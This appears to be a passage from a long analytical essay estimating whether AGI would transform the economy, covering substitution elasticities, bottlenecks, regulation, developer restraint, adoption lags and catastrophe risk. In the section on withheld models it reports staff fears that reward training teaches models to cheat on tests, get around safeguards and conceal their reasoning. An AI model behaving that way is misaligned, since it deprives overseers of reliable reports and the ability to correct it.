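With σ = 0.5 it reduces to

Y = 1 ÷ (p/X + (1−p)/Z)

If AI makes 90% of tasks free, so that *X* is unlimited, the first term in the brackets falls to zero and output is 1 ÷ 0.1, or ten times today's. Better AI cannot raise it any further. A tenfold rise means average growth of 12.2% a year if it takes 20 years and 4.7% a year if it takes 50. If AI makes only 50% of tasks free, output at most doubles.

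Computer scientists call this case Amdahl's law, from a 1967 paper on parallel processors. If a tenth of a job cannot be sped up, the whole job can go at most ten times faster. *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies the law to knowledge work, where the maximum speedup depends only on the fraction of the work that humans must still do.

With σ = 1, the function becomes Y = X^p × Z^(1−p), which has no ceiling. When p is 90%, a thousandfold increase in X raises output about 500-fold, and a millionfold increase raises it about 250,000-fold. With σ = 0.5, the same two increases raise output 9.9-fold and just under 10-fold.

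The tenfold limit also assumes that the people and machines that used to do the free tasks don't move to other tasks. If they all move to the remaining 10% of tasks, *Z* rises tenfold as well, which gives the hundredfold rise that Erdil and Besiroglu describe. The actual limit is probably in between, since only some lawyers could retrain as electricians, and not quickly. The table gives the highest possible output, as a multiple of today's, if nobody switches tasks and (in brackets) if everybody switches and is as productive as before.

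| Share of tasks made free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 (1.8) | 1.5 (2.3) | 3.4 (5.1) | No ceiling |
| 50% | 1.3 (2.7) | 2 (4) | 8 (16) | No ceiling |
| 90% | 2.7 (27) | 10 (100) | 1,000 (10,000) | No ceiling |
| 99% | 7.2 (720) | 100 (10,000) | 1 million (100 million) | No ceiling |

Output can grow quickly even if it has a ceiling. A tenfold rise averages more than 15% growth a year if it happens within 16 years, and more than 30% if it happens within eight.

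Output also rises unevenly. If σ = 0.5, nobody switches tasks, and AI frees another 4.5% of all tasks every year until it reaches 90% after 20 years, output grows by 4.7% in the first year and by 45% in the last, because 4.5% of all tasks is by then a much larger share of the tasks that remain. Growth exceeds 15% in each of the last five years, which would meet the XPT survey's definition of TAI, even though growth averages only 12.2% over the 20 years. If the same process took 50 years, growth would still exceed 15% in the last two. As Erdil and Besiroglu put it, the final tasks are the most valuable to automate because automating them removes the final bottlenecks.

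### Cost disease and weak links

This late surge disappears if the last tasks are the slowest to automate. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones) models an economy where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If that fraction is 1%, σ = 0.5, and people move to whatever work is left, long-run growth is about 2% a year. Machines end up doing nearly everything, yet growth never accelerates and labour still earns about two-thirds of income. To reach 30% growth, machines would have to take over about an eighth of the remaining tasks every year, and investment would have to keep up.

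The model is a version of Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors that improve slowly, such as many services, tend to expand. Further progress in farming then adds little to total growth. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War without any acceleration in economic growth. They extend the argument to a superintelligence that is infinitely productive at some tasks. If the other tasks are essential and hard to improve, they determine how fast the economy grows.

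Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links" and look for them in US data. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines had done only the tasks they already did in 1950, about 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened, so most of the gain came from giving machines more tasks. However, the measure of automation behind these results is weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over, and if the true rate was half what it reported, the minimum gap between the two rates of improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

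They simulate the future with σ = 0.3 under two assumptions about AI. If AI continues the past pace of automation, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and output in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

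Neither simulation starts from the arrival of AGI, so neither gives P(TAI|AGI). But they show how much depends on the speed of automation. In the slow case, it makes almost no difference for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do all tasks or people keep 3% of them forever.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between the two groups largely to different beliefs about how much bottlenecks limit growth. Beliefs about timing also matter. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Charles Jones, Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario in a version of the paper by Jones and Tonetti. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that growth would accelerate once machines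 had taken over the vast majority of weak links, but expects this requirement to delay the large gains.

### Low estimates that leave AGI out

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, or roughly 0.7% in total. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, ten times as much.

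Both figures are about tools rather than AGI. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) note in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that low estimates consider only what recent models such as GPT-4 (2023) can do, while high estimates assume AGI. A forecaster could accept Acemoglu's number and still put P(TAI|AGI) at 90%.

Nordhaus's tests for an approaching growth explosion extrapolate US economic trends and don't assume any particular AI abilities. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017), an earlier version with six tests, defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year. In it, the outcome depends on whether information can replace labour, energy and materials. In a simulation with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth explodes after about 70 years. With an elasticity below 1, better computers eventually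 stop mattering.

The data, which end around 2015, put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour too close to 1 to tell which case applies. Productivity growth had slowed, capital had not grown faster than output, and industries outside information technology showed no hidden gains from it. The two signs of an approaching singularity were rises in capital's share of income and in information's share of the capital stock. At the pace of the time, either share would have taken about a century to reach the level associated with a singularity.

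The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* revises and updates Nordhaus's tests. The Lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because explosive growth would probably require each unit of capital to produce more, which would lower the ratio. Nordhaus's negative result on that test was therefore not much evidence against a singularity. Of the Lab's 12 indicators in July 2026, two gave strong evidence of a transformation (capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in business assets), four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. Growth in output and productivity was normal, and the Lab saw no decisive evidence overall. These results are much as one would expect if AGI is still some years away.

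### Physical work

Physical work is the largest potential bottleneck, because definitions such as LEAP's leave it out. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates the economic gain if AI does only what people can do from home with a computer. GPT-4o classified 34% of US job tasks as remote. The estimate assumes that AI multiplies the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000 and that about half of the people it displaces move to other tasks.

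With σ = 0.5 the US economy roughly doubles, which over a decade is about 7% growth a year. With σ = 10 it grows more than tenfold, or over 25% a year. Jones and Tonetti work out a very similar case, in which AI does a third of the economy's work at no cost, but with σ = 0.3 and nobody switching tasks, and get a one-off gain of 18%. Automating nearly the same share of work therefore raises output by anywhere from 18% to more than 900%, mainly because of σ.

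Epoch AI considers the high value more likely for two reasons. First, about a third of US workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet output fell by only 9.2% at the worst point, and much of that fall may have come from people who stopped working altogether. Second, in studies of skilled and unskilled labour, which roughly correspond to remote and other work, most estimates of the elasticity are between 1 and 3. Correcting for publication bias might raise the estimate to about 4.

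The pandemic is poor evidence for such a large claim. The tasks that moved online were those best suited to remote work, while jobs such as hospital cleaning and firefighting stayed in person. Even a correct estimate from 2020 might not hold if remote labour increased a thousandfold, because firms would first use the cheap labour where it easily replaced other work, and the remaining uses would be those where it was harder to substitute.

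For the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in general, Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. If AI made 90% of tasks free and no workers moved to the remaining tasks, output could rise sevenfold at 0.45 and nearly five-million-fold at 0.87. These estimates also come from past tools and workers, so they do not measure how well AGI's output could substitute for the work AGI cannot do. It seems reasonable to give most weight to values below 1 for physical work, since a building needs both a design and a builder, but the data do not narrow the number further.

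Robots could remove this bottleneck. When Epoch AI published its estimate in 2025, robots that could clean an ordinary suburban home seemed years away, and LeCun's objection suggests that robots still fell well short of people in 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has a more indirect measure, the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital along the whole supply chain. This share would approach 100% if machines could make more machines without people. In July 2026 it was flat or falling slightly.

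The main reply is that AGI would help to build the robots. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes this as part of the prevailing view in San Francisco, and mentions an influential estimate that only four years would separate AI that can do 20% of human tasks from AI that can do all of them. Aghion and colleagues show that an explosion in intelligence would speed up growth in the rest of the economy too if progress at physical tasks accelerates with machine intelligence, but not if some physical limit caps productivity at those tasks.

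Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow progress in robotics one of the more compelling objections to explosive growth, but they think full automation could take at most about 30 to 40 years. Designing a robot is mostly intellectual work that AGI could do, but testing it in real kitchens and building a billion of them would take time. A delay of 10 or 20 years after AGI is therefore much more plausible than a permanent failure.

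### Energy, land, materials and chips

Some inputs would stay scarce even if robots could do all physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu compare the sunlight that reaches the Earth with the energy people use, and find that energy use could grow about a thousandfold. Built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres that are habitable, so it could expand to nearly 70 times its current area. Even if each dollar of output still used as much land and energy as it does now, the economy could grow by 30% a year for about 16 years before land ran out.

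Efficiency would probably also improve. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the first electronic computers. But computing is an unusually favourable case. Aghion and colleagues contrast it with power plants, whose efficiency has improved only modestly and is limited by Carnot's theorem, a law of physics about engines that turn heat into work. O'Neill and colleagues add that people tend to respond to greater efficiency by producing and consuming more, and that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment. That is a strong reason for governments to restrain growth, but the environmental damage might come too late to stop growth by itself.

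Speed of construction is a more serious limit than total supply, because panels must be built before sunlight can be used, and mines before ore can be. China's economy grew about 15% in its best years, which Erdil and Besiroglu take as a sign that 30% is achievable if AI helps with the building. No large economy has come near 30%, so China's record supports the 15% threshold for TAI better than the 30% one.

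The ceilings in the table assume unlimited machine labour, but the supply of chips limits how much work AI can do. If there were only enough chips for AI to add nine times the work that people now put into each task, full automation would raise output no more than tenfold. If the stock of AI chips kept doubling every ten months, it would grow a thousandfold in a little over eight years. A shortage of chips could therefore delay a transformation by several years, and by more if factories and power stations could not keep up with that growth.

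Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to estimate the risk of an unforeseen bottleneck. Growth has become roughly 30 times faster since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped growing with output. A simple rule for extrapolating from so few events gives a 40% chance of another before growth speeds up tenfold, though a single event cannot support much confidence in either direction. Erdil and Besiroglu put the true risk well below 40%, partly because capital and labour together seem to yield much more than explosive growth requires.

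### Experiments and human services

Research also has bottlenecks. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes at least that long, however quickly AI analyses the results. The constant-elasticity function applies to research tasks as it does to production. If σ were 0.5 and AI did 90% of research tasks at no cost while the other 10% went no faster, research would be at most ten times as productive. Productivity growth of 1% a year could then rise to about 10% at first, but would fall again as ideas became harder to find.

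AGI could run more experiments at once, choose them better and replace some with simulations. Aghion and colleagues also suggest that AI might master far more existing knowledge than any human researcher, which would remove one reason why ideas have become harder to find. If ideas have become harder to find because the best discoveries in a field have already been made, cleverer researchers would help much less.

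People may also want other people to provide some services. Jones and Tonetti give running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night as examples of tasks that may stay human for decades. As everything else became cheaper, such services would take up a growing share of spending, and growth would slow towards the rate at which the services improve.

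But spending can move to automated goods instead. Epoch AI gives the example of textiles in the British Industrial Revolution, which became a larger part of the economy as machines made them cheaper. Farming's share shrank, and it is now 1–2% of US output. In Nordhaus's data on US consumption from 1929 to 2012, the goods whose prices fell fastest generally lost a little of their spending share, as Baumol would predict, but the effect on growth was only about 0.1% a year. Communications and information technology were an exception and gained share throughout the period.

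In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) calls work "bottleneck" if growth cannot continue without it and "supplementary" otherwise. If AGI can do all the bottleneck work, the economy grows with its computing power, even if only people do some of the supplementary work. Professional sport is probably supplementary, because producing more energy, medicine and housing does not require more football. Care of the elderly is harder to classify. If families refused to accept machines for it at any price, it would become a bottleneck in measured output, though not in the production of anything else.

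### What would have to be true

For bottlenecks alone to prevent a transformation, AGI must leave a substantial share of work undone, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between that work and the rest must be well below 1, and the people and machines freed from other tasks must be unable to do much more of it. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth could plausibly be blocked if 25% of tasks remain unautomated and σ is about a third, though they consider both values unfavourable to such growth. With those values, output can at most double if nobody switches to the remaining tasks, or rise eightfold if everybody does, which over 20 years is growth of about 11% a year. The shortage must also last beyond the deadline set for the transformation, and machines must take over the last tasks slowly enough to avoid a surge in growth.

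Under the LEAP definition of AGI, all of this is plausible for a decade or two. If AGI ends scarcity in a third of the economy and σ is 0.5, output rises by between 50% and 130%. Growth averages above 15% a year only if the whole rise takes no more than about three to six years. The probability of transformation then depends mostly on how soon capable robots follow.

It is much harder to believe if AGI means machines that do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of human labor, because very few tasks would then remain as bottlenecks. A forecaster who still believes it has to expect energy, materials, the pace of construction or a strong preference for human services to stop the acceleration early, and has to explain why the limit is so far below what land and sunlight allow. To conclude that AGI would *never* transform the world, they would also have to think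 the limit is permanent.

These doubts are correlated, because leftover physical work, slow experiments and human services all matter a great deal if σ is 0.3 and much less if it is close to 1. A forecaster who gave each a 20% chance of preventing a transformation, and treated them as independent, would calculate a 51% chance that none of them does. If a low σ is the common cause, the three would tend to occur together, and that chance could be as high as 80%.

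## Allowing for regulation, restraint and slow adoption

A government could forbid the use of AGI, its developers could keep it to themselves, or employers could take decades to adopt it. These obstacles affect the timing of the gains differently, though forecasters often merge them into one allowance for "society". A ban or a decision to withhold a model postpones the gains, which can arrive quickly once the model is allowed or released, while slow adoption spreads them over more years. If TAI means effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's at any date, only a permanent obstacle would prevent it. If TAI means growth above 15% or 30% a year, slow adoption can prevent it permanently, because a tenfold rise in output spread evenly over 60 years is growth of less than 4% a year.

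The definition of AGI determines which probability some of this doubt lowers. LEAP counts only commercially available systems as AGI, so the chance that a developer never sells its model lowers P(AGI). If AGI is defined by capability, the same model is AGI, and the chance that it is withheld lowers P(TAI|AGI) instead.

### Legal limits

Erdil and Besiroglu describe several ways governments could slow AI down. Governments could restrict the largest training runs, and Erdil and Besiroglu think such limits would be enforceable for some time on runs above roughly 10²⁷ operations. They could also interpret intellectual property law in a way that keeps training data from developers. Either measure would mostly delay AGI itself. Governments could also bar AI from working without human supervision in places such as courtrooms and hospitals, which would create an artificial bottleneck even once AGI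 existed.

Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology held back by rules. US utilities completed none of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and the early 2000s, although high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also discouraged construction. France built reactors throughout the 1970s and 1980s and got about three-quarters of its electricity from them by 1990. Worldwide, the nuclear share of electricity peaked at about 17% in the mid-1990s and had fallen to about 9% by 2023. Supersonic flight is a smaller example, as the US government banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973 and kept the ban for more than 50 years.

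These cases show that rules can hold back a working technology for half a century. But both technologies had good substitutes, because coal and gas could generate the electricity and slower aircraft could carry the passengers. A country that gave up AGI might lose far more. If two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 30%, the first will be about a tenth the size of the second after ten years. Few governments would accept falling that far behind for long, especially if the faster-growing country were a military rival.

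For this reason, Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than nuclear energy regulation. Governments do cooperate on arms control, but imperfectly, and nine states now have nuclear weapons. Though that may be tolerable for weapons, a ban on AGI with nine exceptions would almost certainly fail, because even a small exception can eventually change total world output.

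Suppose that countries producing 10% of world output allow AGI and grow by 30% a year, while the rest of the world bans it and grows by 3%. World growth is 5.7% in the first year, but the countries that allow AGI make up a larger share of output each year, and world growth passes 15% after about eight and a half years. If they start with 1% of world output, reaching 15% growth takes about 19 years. This assumes that they can obtain chips, energy and materials, and that nobody stops them by force. A trade embargo by the rest of the world could plausibly hold back a small country, but probably not a large one with its own chip industry.

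Erdil and Besiroglu find their closest precedent for restricting a technology with very large gains in the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s England prohibited skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and by the 1840s the government had repealed the bans as futile. This is good evidence that valuable technology leaks across borders, but weaker evidence about a worldwide ban, because England wanted to keep its machines to itself and was using them as fast as it could.

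Enforcement would also become harder over time. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result in computer vision every 9 to 16 months, and they expect hardware prices to halve every two and a half years. If those rates held for a decade, a training run that cost $1 billion at the start would cost roughly $6,000 to $350,000 at the end. A government that can watch a few dozen enormous data centres could hardly watch everyone with a few hundred thousand dollars. The rates might not hold under a ban, since developers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments.

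Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation may well delay the economic effects of AI but is "unlikely" to block explosive growth. Their argument is strong against a ban lasting many decades but less convincing against a ten-year delay, which would be enough to push those effects past the deadlines in many forecasts. Advanced AI still needs large data centres that are hard to hide, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that visible failures of AI systems could frighten governments into action. The American and Chinese governments might be able to impose a delay by themselves at first, because companies in those two countries train the leading models.

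The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed such an agreement in a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, the United States and China would pause frontier research for a couple of years and monitor each other for cheating. Semafor's columnist considers such cooperation close to a fairy tale. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that its members are "not exactly de-growthers", and even with a pause the economy would keep growing as companies built more data centres and put existing AI to wider use.

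A pause before AGI makes a transformation by a fixed date such as 2040 less likely. But it does not shorten a period counted from AGI's arrival, and it may give manufacturers time to build more chips and better robots. The transformation could then follow AGI sooner than it would have without a pause. Only a limit that remains in force after AGI arrives clearly lowers the probability of transformation within ten years of AGI.

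### Models that developers withhold

A developer can also hold back when no law requires it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment (making AI act in line with human intentions), and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

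Those gaps limit how long one company can delay a transformation on its own. If the leader never released its best model, an American rival would have something comparable within months, and a Chinese developer probably within about a year. A ten-year delay would require every company able to build AGI, including companies that do not yet exist, to hold back for that long. That seems unlikely without laws in several countries.

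Critics doubt that Anthropic has given up much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original training date, so they can't check the delay. The company also released new models in September and November 2026 while calling for a slower pace. It gave up more by holding back its model Mythos from February to June, which Amodei said probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

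Postponing one training run by six weeks probably delays overall AI progress by less than six weeks, because other research can continue and rival companies have not stopped.

Amodei also wants the law to make all frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested these rules in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

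Delays of this size hardly change P(TAI|AGI). Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a transformation at about 4% per year around the deadline. If the 60-day rule delayed everything by 126 days, the forecaster's total probability would fall by only 1.4 percentage points.

Another of Amodei's proposals could matter much more, because it has no fixed end. WSOC-TV reports that he wants to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. The length of such a block would depend on how hard the safety problem is. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He believes companies can build AI safely, and in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace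 the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project that reducing the risk that far would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much too short. But Lifland would resume development, as slowly as possible, if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead.

Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI think the problem is already serious. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described a rapidly widening gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the Axios report, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff have debated whether to keep future models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones. They worry that training by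 reward teaches models to cheat on tests and get around safeguards, and that models increasingly conceal their reasoning. Others think these problems can be fixed. Both companies said safety measures could slow their releases, but neither promised to withhold a model permanently.

Even a model that never goes on sale can have large effects. For example, the Anthropic mathematician who presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis used an unreleased version of Claude. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that one option being considered is offering the most advanced systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. A company could also use an internal model to design the next one. An Anthropic spokesperson implicitly conceded this by saying that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

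Withholding AGI from the public would therefore keep it out of most offices, where adoption would otherwise be easiest, but it might still be used in research, and a transformation could begin there. But to raise world output by 15% in a year, the resulting discoveries would have to reach factories, hospitals and power stations, and by then the developer would have given up much of its restraint.

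### Slow adoption

Electricity is the standard example of a technology that took decades to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David described the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors provided only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The share passed half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged in the following decade, some 40 years after the first stations opened.

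A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all its machines through shafts and belts. Replacing that engine with an electric motor saved some fuel and changed little else. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the flow of work. Many owners delayed these changes until their old equipment wore out.

Computers followed a similar path. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, yet US labour productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995. It then grew by nearly 3% a year for about a decade before slowing again. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag was shorter for newer technologies. Poor countries raise that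 average considerably, so it overstates the delay in the economies that produce most of the world's output.

A rough calculation shows how such lags affect growth. Suppose AGI eventually multiplies output by a fixed factor, adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve (slow, then fast, then slow again), and the logarithm of output rises in proportion to adoption. Growth from AGI in the fastest year is then as follows.

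| Time for adoption to rise from 10% to 90% | Output eventually doubles | Output rises tenfold | Output rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8% | 29% | 66% |
| 20 years | 4% | 13% | 29% |
| 40 years | 2% | 7% | 13% |

If adoption takes 40 years, even a hundredfold rise might not reach the 15% threshold, although ordinary growth from other sources could make up the difference. If it takes ten years, a tenfold rise easily reaches the threshold. AI limited to remote work might produce roughly a doubling if it substituted poorly for other labour, and a doubling falls short of the threshold at any of these speeds.

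The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption as separate processes. New methods can appear quickly, but people, organisations and laws change slowly, so they expect the economic effects to take decades. In fields such as medicine and criminal justice, where errors can have serious consequences, institutions often still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust headline figures for AI use. In one survey, 40% of American adults said they used generative AI in August 2024, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

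Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. Their view is compatible with an effect at Level 8 on the Technological Richter Scale, but not with 30% growth soon after AGI. They expect people to remain in control of AI and more and more jobs to consist of supervising it, so human organisations would continue to set the pace of change.

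The main reply to the argument that adoption would be slow is that AGI could do much of the work of adoption itself. When factories switched to electric motors, their owners had to design new buildings around them. An AI that can do any remote job could start with the same email, documents and software as the person it replaced, then write programs to connect the firm's systems, train the staff and redesign the office. It would still need permission to see confidential files, and somebody would have to be liable for its mistakes, but a firm can overcome these obstacles much faster than it can replace a factory.

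Competition would also speed up adoption. An established hospital or bank might take 20 years to reorganise, but a new company could build its business around AI from the start and take the older one's customers. Licensing rules would protect hospitals and banks from such rivals much better than software companies. The calculation about bans also applies here. If the fastest adopters produced 10% of world output and could grow by 30% a year, they would account for most of world growth within a decade, however slow everyone else was.

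Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates the "diffusion gap" between AGI, which it defines as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the point when AI actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from invaluable in most jobs to present in most jobs, but AI companies' revenue has grown faster than PC companies' did at the same stage.

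If a transformation required AI to do half of all knowledge work, these estimates would put P(TAI|AGI) at 25% at most with a three-year deadline and 50% at most with a ten-year one. It might not require that much, because AI could speed up research and robot manufacturing while most offices worked as before. But automating half of knowledge work may not be enough for 15% growth. Ten years is a reasonable central estimate for the gap, but it is based on one writer's judgement and a comparison with a single technology.

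The history of electricity and computers is a better guide to weak AGI than to strong AGI. A system that does a third of office work and needs constant checking resembles the computer, so a lag of 20 years or more would not be surprising. A machine that can do nearly all human work should spread faster because, unlike any earlier technology, it could carry out its own installation, but nobody can estimate from past cases how much faster.

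### Measured effects by late 2026

By late 2026, AI had clearly changed how much companies spent, but it had much less effect on how much the economy could produce. The economist Jason Furman estimates that spending on US data centres and the equipment in them has reached about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to calculate that the construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, because companies import most of the equipment. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices, the gain was about 0.6%. Both figures measure extra demand and exclude any gain from using AI to produce more. Furman describes the signs of such gains as "debatable and not large".

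US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson sees this as the upward part of a "J-curve", in which firms that adopt a major technology first lose productivity while they retrain staff and reorganise, and gain later. The Decoder objects that spending on AI infrastructure might explain the growth instead, but Furman's calculation suggests that such spending explains at most a small part of it. A better objection is that the faster growth probably reflects causes older than generative AI, as four Federal Reserve economists find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They also report that most firms use AI very little or not at all, and think that most of the transition is still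 ahead.

Employment data provide somewhat stronger evidence. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and at RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo helped to set up after serving as commerce secretary, found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers mostly reduced their numbers by not hiring rather than by dismissing people. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

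*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study of payroll records, deals with some of these alternatives. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Experienced workers' employment was stable. The result held without technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, and the decline was concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work rather than assisting with it. AI therefore probably caused at least some of the fall.

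Even if AI were the cause of all 1.5 million missing jobs, they would be about 4.5% of white-collar employment and less than 1% of the US workforce. That is serious for young people looking for work, but it is a very small part of what a transformation would involve.

These modest effects are useful evidence about P(TAI|AGI) only for someone who thinks AGI already exists. Suppose such a person dates AGI to 2023 and initially gives it a 50% chance of transforming the world within ten years. Suppose also that effects this small after three years would occur in 60% of cases where the transformation happens within the ten years and 95% of cases where it doesn't. The estimate should then fall to about 39%.

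National statistics also cannot show whether AI is not yet capable enough or is capable but used properly by few firms. Firms that have adopted it most thoroughly are more informative. If their output per worker also grew at an ordinary rate, the limit would lie mainly in the technology. Anthropic is among the heaviest users, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with much of the speed-up due to help from AI. This suggests that slow adoption is part of the explanation. But AI companies are unusually well placed to use AI, because their work is mostly software and their staff build the tools themselves. Comparable figures from a hospital, a law firm or a construction company would be much better evidence of how quickly AGI could spread.

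## Allowing for catastrophe

Regulation and slow adoption delay the effects of AGI, but a catastrophe could prevent them altogether. The chance of a war, pandemic or depression that AGI didn't cause lowers P(TAI|AGI) under any definition of TAI that requires actual effects, because such an event could stop AGI from spreading. AGI could also cause a catastrophe itself. That would count as a transformation if TAI means a change in the world's course, but not if it means growth.

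### Catastrophes with other causes

Forecasters consider a very large catastrophe unlikely in any given decade. According to Hadshar, superforecasters in the XPT gave a 3.85% chance that, by 2050, some catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. (The Second World War killed about 3%.) They gave a 0.73% chance of one caused by AI. That leaves about 3 percentage points for other catastrophes over 28 years, or roughly 1% per decade.

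Smaller disasters are more likely, and some could still delay AGI by years. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, and a war could destroy them without killing anything close to 10% of humanity. Such events lower the probability of meeting a deadline, like the 2043 one in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast, but they hardly change P(TAI|AGI) when there is no deadline, because economies recover. If output fell by 30% and then grew by 30% a year, it would pass its old peak in about 16 months. With a ten-year deadline, a disaster would have to cause a delay lasting much of the decade to prevent a transformation.

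### Failure or transformation

Forecasters with the same beliefs can report different values of P(TAI|AGI) because they treat catastrophe differently. Suppose three forecasters all think there is a 20% chance that AGI causes a catastrophe before it speeds up growth, and a 60% chance of explosive growth if it doesn't. One who uses a growth definition would report 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. One who uses the broad definition would count the catastrophe too and report 68%. One who assumes no catastrophe would report 60%.

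The gap between 48% and 68% is the probability that catastrophe comes first. If safety research halved that probability to 10%, the growth figure would rise to 54% and the broad one would fall to 64%. A fall in P(TAI|AGI) can therefore be a good sign, because it can result from a lower risk of catastrophe. If the economy grew explosively for a decade and AI then killed everyone, that would be a transformation under both definitions.

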